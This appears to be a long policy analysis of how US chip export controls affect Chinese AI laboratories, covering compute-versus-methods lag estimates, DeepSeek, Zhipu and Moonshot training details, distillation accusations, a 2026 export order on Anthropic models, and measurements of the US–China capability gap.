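Researchers disagree about whether recent progress came mainly from more compute or from better methods. For a follower whose compute keeps pace, this makes no difference, because the lag depends only on the product *a* × *c*. For a follower whose compute is frozen, it makes a big difference. In this invented comparison, effective compute always grows 24-fold a year and the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute:

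| What drives progress | *a* | *c* | Lag if follower's compute keeps pace | Lag if its compute is frozen | Growth of frozen lag per year of leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly compute | 3 | 8 | 8.7 months | 25 months | 23 months |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 8.7 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Mostly methods | 12 | 2 | 8.7 months | 11 months | 3 months |

If AI progress comes mostly from compute, controls that stop China's compute from growing will soon leave its best models years behind. If progress comes mostly from methods, and those methods spread, even a complete freeze on China's compute adds only a few months to the delay each year.

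The best recent evidence that compute matters comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The study covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and compares each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses a regression to divide the differences in scores among compute, methods that everyone shares, the skill of particular companies, and factors specific to each model. Tenfold more compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Among the leading models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

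Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. At that rate, and with *c* at 4, a lab with a tenth of the compute would be about 11 months behind, or nearly two years if its compute stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to dominate AI for long without better access to compute. This is the strongest evidence that chip controls can slow China's best models as well as its wider industry.

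But their figure for leading models depends heavily on which models they compare. They start with Llama 2 70B, the best model of its period in their data, and end with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used almost 5,000 times as much training compute less than two years later. Much of this increase happened before their comparison begins, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, with more than ten times the compute of Llama 2, when Llama 2 came out. At the usual rate of fourfold a year, compute would have grown about tenfold over the same period. That is close to the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, so the two would have contributed almost equally.

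Mertens and colleagues found that methods mattered much more for models behind the leading ones. The compute a major developer needed to reach a fairly low score on the test fell 50-fold over the period. This is the access effect, and it suggests that chip controls can do little to keep older capabilities out of China. Efficiency also varied within companies. After accounting for compute and release date, models near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of their compute as models near the bottom.

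Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes the opposite view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at something, used less than 10^26 operations.

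In Kaplan's data, the biggest model is not always the most capable. GPT-4.5, the last model in Mertens and colleagues' comparison, had a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI released shortly after the period their data cover. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 only 137. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.5.

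These comparisons don't completely separate methods from compute, since reinforcement learning also uses chips. The 10^26 figure is better evidence because it includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. GPT-4 had already passed 10^25 operations in early 2023. If a leading model in 2026 needs less than 10^26, the compute in such runs has at most roughly doubled each year, as in the bottom row of the table. But Kaplan wrote "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

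The two accounts probably disagree less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, just as reinforcement learning was becoming a much larger part of training, and Kaplan is mainly describing what came after. Kaplan also counts better data and tricks known to only one company as algorithmic progress, while the 7.5-fold gain excludes both because it covers only what the whole field shares. Compute may well have driven most of the progress in 2023 and 2024 and a smaller part since.

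If Kaplan is right, the controls cannot keep a Chinese laboratory from doing a leading training run. If its H100s reach 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the final run of V3. A cluster of 30,000 chips could finish it in a little over three months. That is about 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Several of China's richest companies could afford this, but they might not get a model as good as Anthropic's, because they may not know how Anthropic trained it.

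### If the leader keeps its methods secret

In the example so far, both laboratories have the same methods at the same time. This was nearly true in practice when leading companies published their work. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery at other laboratories.

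Anthropic acts as if its methods are valuable. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors and that disclosing even its compute figures weakens its competitive position, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid disclosing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

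Secrecy is easy to add to the formula. If the follower gets each new method *d* years after the leader, then

lag in years = (ln *k* + *d* × ln *a*) / ln(*a* × *c*).

With the original values of *k* = 10, *a* = 6 and *c* = 4, learning the methods six months late raises the lag from 8.7 months to 12. Learning them a year late raises it to 15.5 months, the same lag as if the leader had 60 times the compute instead of ten times. For the laboratory that had concentrated its country's chips and faced a ratio of only 2.5, a year's delay from secrecy would raise the lag from 3.5 months to about 10.

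Secrecy matters most when progress comes mainly from methods. With *a* = 12 and *c* = 2, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but a year behind on methods, would be more than nine months behind in capability. That is slightly longer than the lag from a tenfold shortage of chips without secrecy. So someone who observes a nine-month lag cannot tell from its length whether export controls or the leader's secrecy caused it.

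By the same formula, a follower whose methods get 2.5 times as much out of each operation makes up for having 2.5 times less compute. But if the follower publishes its methods while the leader keeps its own methods secret, the leader can adopt the follower's and restore the original gap.

A shortage of chips could delay a laboratory's methods as well as its training runs, because some methods work better in larger runs and researchers need chips to test new ideas. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. If the benefit grows steadily in between, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets about 1.3 times less from the technique. This would lengthen a lag of 8.7 months by about one month, and more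 if many techniques behave this way. In a model used in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), software progress depends almost as much on research compute as on researchers' labour.

Secrets can also leak all at once. Parrack warns that the American lead means little if China can close most of the gap overnight by stealing models or copying algorithmic secrets, and doubts that American laboratories are on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. In the example with a year of secrecy, a follower that stole all the leader's methods would cut its lag from 15.5 months to 8.7. The remaining 8.7 months would persist unless it also stole the finished model, because it would still have only a tenth of the leader's compute.

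## How Chinese laboratories built leading models with restricted chips

Since the controls began, three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, have released models nearly as good as the best American ones. They used chips they already had or could rent, methods other researchers had published and, if American officials are right, the outputs of American models. Chip controls can restrict access only to the chips.

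### The supercomputer case of 2015

The US government had tried to block a single Chinese computing achievement before. Tianhe-2, which belongs to China's National University of Defense Technology, had led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2013. It ran on Intel processors, and the university planned to roughly double its speed with newer ones. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to supply them because the department believed China was using such machines for nuclear weapons research.

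In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 and kept first place for two years. The refusal may have encouraged Chinese spending on processors, but it can hardly have produced TaihuLight, which critics of export controls often cite as proof that the refusal backfired. A machine of that size takes years to design, and engineers in the Sunway programme had already built a smaller supercomputer with their own chips by 2011.

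The refusal delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by about three years. The upgraded machine, planned for 2015, entered the TOP500 ranking only in 2018, with Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's. China still kept the record because it had a second project, TaihuLight, that did not need the American part. But TaihuLight was weaker than its rank suggested. The TOP500 measures how fast a computer solves a huge set of linear equations, a task in which slow memory matters little. On a second test, closer to how scientific programs use memory, TaihuLight reached 0.3% of its theoretical peak and finished behind the older Tianhe-2.

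### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 export rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company's engineers did this.

The largest saving came from using only part of the model at a time. In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. An additional expert processes every token.

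Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main run took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

If all 671 billion of V3's parameters had been active, its training run would have taken 18 times as many operations, and the same cluster would have needed 2.7 years instead of 54 days. The real reduction is smaller, because DeepSeek could have matched V3 with a smaller model that used all its parameters.

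Google researchers had applied this idea to language models in 2017. Its weakness is that a router may start to favour a few experts. Those experts then get more training and improve, so the router favours them even more and the others learn almost nothing. Earlier designs penalised uneven use, but a strong penalty also made the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert a small bonus in the router's choice. The training software raises the bonus for experts that get too few tokens and lowers it for those that get too many.

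They also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so if a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large entry makes many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers their own scales, so an outlier affects only its own group. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. The engineers therefore moved the running total to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

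The next problem was memory. As a model generates text, it stores a record of all earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, so that it need not reprocess the whole text for each new token. In long conversations, this cache takes up much of the chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and limits how many users the chip can serve. DeepSeek's "latent attention" stores a short summary of each token and rebuilds the full entries from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this reduces the cache by up to 93.3%, to about one-fifteenth of its original size.

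DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow links. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, which would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds batches of text through the cluster from both ends, so that a chip can compute on one batch while it exchanges data for another. The engineers also limited each token to four servers. A token crosses the slower network once to reach each server, and faster links inside the server carry it to the right chips. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800, about 15%, to manage this traffic, though full-speed H100s would have needed some units for it too.

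DeepSeek's V3 took far fewer chip-hours to train than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and nearly all of the difference came from using fewer parameters per token. Meta trained Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token, on H100s with full-speed links. That took about 11.5 times as many operations and chip-hours as V3, so DeepSeek got about as much work per hour from its slowed chips as Meta got from unrestricted ones, around 35% of their rated 16-bit speed. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and scheduling made up for the slow links and the extra traffic between experts.

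#### What the $5.6 million covers

The main training run took 2,664,000 of the chip-hours behind DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and fine-tuning took 5,000. The figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments. It almost certainly also leaves out the cost of building the R1-series model that V3 learned reasoning from during fine-tuning, since the $10,000 listed for fine-tuning could hardly pay for that.

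DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3 on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek adjusted its parameters to make solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. Using the group's average removes the need to train a second large model to predict the scores, as other methods do. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, again excluding the cost of V3 and of earlier experiments.

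Rumours later put the cost of Moonshot's K2 Thinking model at $4.6 million. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, replied that a single figure cannot capture exploration and failed experiments, according to Zhang (2025). Moonshot, too, was using H800s at the time.

#### Chips that DeepSeek already had

In July 2024, five months before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also thought Chinese laboratories might need up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and their use of data were each about half as efficient. Liang was speaking to a Chinese business audience before Washington had taken much notice of DeepSeek, so he had little reason to exaggerate the effect of the controls.

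His statement is compatible with V3's success, because one training run is a small part of what a laboratory does with its chips. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 rules. At 35% of their rated speed, these chips could have completed V3's main training run in about five weeks. They would probably have been slower, since the A100 lacks the 8-bit format that V3 used and the cluster had slower links than Nvidia's standard servers, but even at half that speed the run would have taken about ten weeks.

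Stricter thresholds in 2022 would therefore have made V3 harder to train, but not impossible. Heim's claim that the H800 and similar chips enabled DeepSeek's rise is more convincing for the company's work as a whole, including running experiments, serving users and developing later models, than for V3's training run alone.

### The models of 2026

By 2026 the leading Chinese models were much larger. The table applies the same formula to each model's main training run. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of the compute.

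| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training text | Operations | Training chips | Chips for running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s | H800s |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Unclear | Adapted to seven Chinese chip families |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Reportedly H800s and Huawei 910Cs | Huawei, Cambricon and others |
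| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Reportedly 20,000 Nvidia chips, type disputed | Tested on Nvidia H200s and other makers' chips |

DeepSeek's main training run grew threefold in about a year and a half, or roughly doubled each year, while the largest runs worldwide had been growing about fourfold a year. V4-Pro's run was still small enough for a rich company to manage easily, since 10,000 H800s could have finished it in about a month.

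#### DeepSeek V4

V4's engineers focused on long texts. They merged the cached entries of neighbouring tokens and had part of the model read only the entries that seemed relevant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed. In September, DeepSeek compressed the cache further in a smaller model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents this as a way to cut the cost of running AI agents on long tasks.

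The V4 report also calculates how fast the links between chips need to be. Each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and faster links add little beyond that. Huawei's 950DT, which performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, would therefore need around 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, well below the level at which the 2022 rule restricted a chip. Slow links like the H800's would now do little to hold back a model of this design.

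DeepSeek tested the relevant software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Kumar and Sahu report in *From Chips to LLMs* that DeepSeek and Huawei worked together before V4's launch, and that eight Chinese chipmakers were running the model on the day of its release. They call V4 a transition to a "fully domestic Chinese stack", but this is an overstatement, because they also report that it is disputed which chips were used for training and that these probably included Nvidia H800s. V4 is good evidence that China can run a leading model on its own chips, but much weaker evidence that it can train one on them.

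#### Zhipu's GLM-5

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it almost anything. In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu describes adapting its model to chips from Huawei, Cambricon and five other Chinese makers. This work covers the software for running the model, so it does not show which chips Zhipu used for training.

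GLM-5 shows how much one Chinese laboratory can gain from another's papers. Its developer, Zhipu, took the compressed cache from DeepSeek, along with sparse attention, a method in which the model uses only the earlier tokens that matter. DeepSeek trained on 943.7 billion tokens to add sparse attention to its own model, while Zhipu needed only 20 billion. Zhipu reports that the method halves the chip cost of handling texts of 128,000 tokens. A laboratory that borrows a method also avoids the failed experiments behind it.

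Methods also came from the United States. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters in response to its errors. Muon makes training faster. Moonshot adapted it to large models and published the result, and DeepSeek and Zhipu then adopted it with their own changes.

#### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), a better design and better data let K3 get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as K2, the model from a year earlier. Each layer has 896 experts and sends each token to 16 of them.

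K3 also saves memory. codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that about three-quarters of its layers replace the cache, which grows with the conversation, with a fixed-size table in which old entries fade and new ones overwrite similar ones. The other layers use DeepSeek's compressed cache. Based on codepointer's figures, a million-token conversation would need about 4.6 terabytes of memory with ordinary attention, as much as 32 H200s hold. It would need 107 gigabytes with DeepSeek's method in every layer, and it needs 28 with K3's mixture, a fifth of one H200's memory. Better methods can therefore take the place of a good deal of HBM, the part that most limits Huawei's production.

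Training K3 still took a lot of chips. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips from the cloud business of Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several of Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and would not name the chips. Nvidia's page for K3 lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, so nobody outside Moonshot can calculate the size of the run. If K3 was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, its main run took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which 20,000 H200s could have done in about five weeks.

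The location of the chips is also unclear. If they were H200s in China, they probably did not arrive under the January 2026 rule. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Kumar and Sahu.

American officials suspect that Moonshot also had better chips. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan, *White House*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had access to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. Renting such chips abroad was generally legal at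 the time.

In November, Bloomberg found documents for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that the price was about $2 million per server, roughly 350% above the American rate, and that the owner had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies doing any business with the owner. The deal dates from August, so Moonshot cannot have used these servers to train K3, and at the usual eight chips per server they would add only 256 chips to its 20,000. The deal is mainly evidence of how much a Chinese laboratory may be willing to pay for the newest chips.

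K3's success differed from R1's. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that this was not a discount price. Moonshot also used about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3, and its chips were export-grade Nvidia hardware or better.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token show where the student went wrong. Outsiders who use a company's model over the internet usually get little more than its finished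 text, so a student they train learns less from each answer.

A model's written output alone can transfer much of its ability to another model. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these, based on Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. R1 itself, with 20 times as many parameters, solved about 80%. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, solved 47%. A team led by Stanford researchers later raised a Qwen model of this size from about 27% to 50% on the same competition by training it on only 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model.

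A thousand examples can improve a model's mathematical reasoning only because the model learned most of the mathematics in its main training run and just has to learn to reason at length. Distillation helps much less when that knowledge is missing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the models improved little on tests of factual knowledge and coding because they had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own experiments that going beyond existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

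#### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of an even larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and ran an internal platform for "large scale distillation against US models". *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reports that the US government is investigating.

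Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, so its counts deserve some weight. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the data. Kratsios published no evidence for his claim about K3.

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The fullest Chinese reply is an older one from DeepSeek, which OpenAI had accused in January 2025. In its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in V3's main training. It added that its text came from the web, where many pages contain answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. That explanation is plausible for a base model, but it does not address what other Chinese laboratories did in later stages of training.

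If the counts are right, the campaigns were large enough to matter for those later stages. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would be four times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its small models to reason. But the campaigns were far too small to replace a main training run. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to train V4-Pro. Distillation could have reduced these laboratories' need for experiments, expert-written examples and reinforcement learning, but they still needed thousands of chips to build a base model good enough to benefit from it.

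### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models for the first time. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had included a control on model parameters, but the government never enforced it. The new order covered Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as an instruction to deny access to all foreign nationals. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as a licence requirement that also covered foreigners living in the United States. Under either description, foreign nationals could not use the models before a licence was granted.

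Officials cited a possible way to bypass the models' safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. In June, the department allowed release to some trusted partners, and by the end of the month it had reversed the ban on Fable 5.

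Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders cannot stop the spread of AI. They say that chip controls did not open a lasting gap, and that cutting off a service people depend on sends them to alternatives, most of which are Chinese and open-weight. They point out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of such restrictions, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen a day later. The timing is weak evidence, because models take much longer than a day to build. Zhipu's model was already nearly finished, so the order could at most have influenced when the company released it.

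They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most engineers at American laboratories out of their employers' best models, since up to 70% of the technical staff are foreign-born. But many of these people have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules do not normally treat as foreign. The share locked out would probably be well below 70%, though still large enough to disrupt a laboratory.

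The stronger part of their argument is that an order on one company's model does not affect models that other people build. No American order can recall K3 or GLM-5.2, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. But the capability that worried officials had not yet spread to these models. In July, British and American government testers gave K3 41 recent security flaws to exploit. It never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. An order could therefore still withhold that capability, at least for a while, though disabling the model for every customer is a drastic way to do it.

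### Which controls could close each route

A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's is almost impossible to prevent, because it needs only about 2,000 chips and High-Flyer's A100s were in China before the export controls began.

K3 is a better target. If Moonshot's 20,000 chips were H200s in one foreign data centre, they would be about 26 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, and their owner would now need a licence to obtain them for a customer like Moonshot. If they were in China, only better enforcement against smuggling could have kept them out. The January 2026 rule loosens the controls, and 20,000 H200s are just 2% of the number it could allow into China. A government that wanted to prevent another model like K3 would have to tighten that rule too, or rely on Beijing to keep refusing the chips.

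Export controls cannot take back methods such as latent attention, sparse attention and Muon, which are already in public papers. Chinese laboratories wrote many of those papers themselves. American companies can keep their newest methods secret, which would slow laboratories that copy those methods, but secrecy cannot stop Chinese researchers from finding their own.

Distillation depends on American models, and the companies that run them are best placed to limit it, by checking who their customers are and looking for unusual patterns of use. A general order like June's would stop it more thoroughly, but would also cut off every legitimate foreign customer. Even if distillation were stopped completely, Chinese laboratories would still have their base models and their own reinforcement learning.

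Chip controls will matter more if the largest training runs keep growing. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), Moonshot is planning a K4 significantly larger than K3 and is looking for more Blackwell chips to train it. A laboratory can rent 256 Blackwell chips from a drone distributor, but a cluster of 100,000 would be much harder to obtain and hide.

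## How far Chinese models trail, and how much of the gap the controls explain

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones on most broad tests, and closer on everyday tasks. The controls probably account for part of this lag, perhaps two or three months. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their developers could buy any chip they wanted.

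### The measurements

The longest series on the gap comes from Epoch AI, whose capability index combines many tests into one scale. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since 2023 the top model has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data behind this average end in December 2025, but people still quote it. In August, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put the current lag at about seven months.

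Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, since four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese, according to BOFIT. Leaving out China's closed models makes little difference. In April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly less than Moonshot's open K2.6 at 151.6.

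The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April on nine sets of problems in cyber security, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treats models like students sitting an exam and assumes that

odds of solving a task = e^(model's ability − task's difficulty).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the scores so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 12 times in 13. V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

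CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has made a similar comparison for cyber skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Other organisations report the gap as a percentage. Stanford University put it at 2.7% in March 2026, based on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that by October the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record.

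Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, drew the most dramatic headlines. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages) on the voting site Arena. K3 also ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), used K3's early results to estimate its lag in months. On an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Epoch's method gave K3 a score of about 155.5, between two OpenAI models from February and March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months.

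| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Stanford | March 2026 | User votes | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, public and private tests | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Chinese and US models | 6% |
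| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch's method | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | About 3% |

Chinese and American labs have both released stronger models since July. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra. The K3 figures therefore describe the summer, and the lag may have grown or shrunk since.

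### Why the figures disagree

Percentages are a poor measure of how far Chinese models trail. Scores on a voting leaderboard have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing which answers people prefer. If the leader scores 1,500, a model 2.7% behind scores about 1,460, and on the usual chess-style scale users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Similar gaps can also produce very different percentages on other scales. In April, K2.6 was 4% below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's. Gaps measured in months are easier to compare, but they also depend on the tests and on how the analyst counts.

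#### Public and private tests

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 trails American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. Their results differ little on well-known public tests. In CAISI's runs, V4 scored 90% on a set of hard science questions against 96% for GPT-5.5, and 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions against 96% to 100%. Both models solve nearly all of these problems, so these tests can't show how far apart the models are.

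The differences were much larger on the two tests that developers could not easily have prepared for. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen, they scored 46% and 79%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the test's questions may end up in the training text by accident.

CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. However, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check its setup. UK AISI also found that V4 was further behind on harder work. V4 matched a model released five months earlier on short cyber tasks, but did worse than one released seven months earlier on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

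#### Everyday use and hard tasks

Arena voters mostly see answers to ordinary requests, which several models handle well, so style can decide the vote. The Artificial Analysis index also leans towards common work, with 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

K3 did much worse on hard problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack, while the most capable American models got to between 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best open model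 a month before, had averaged only 11 steps.

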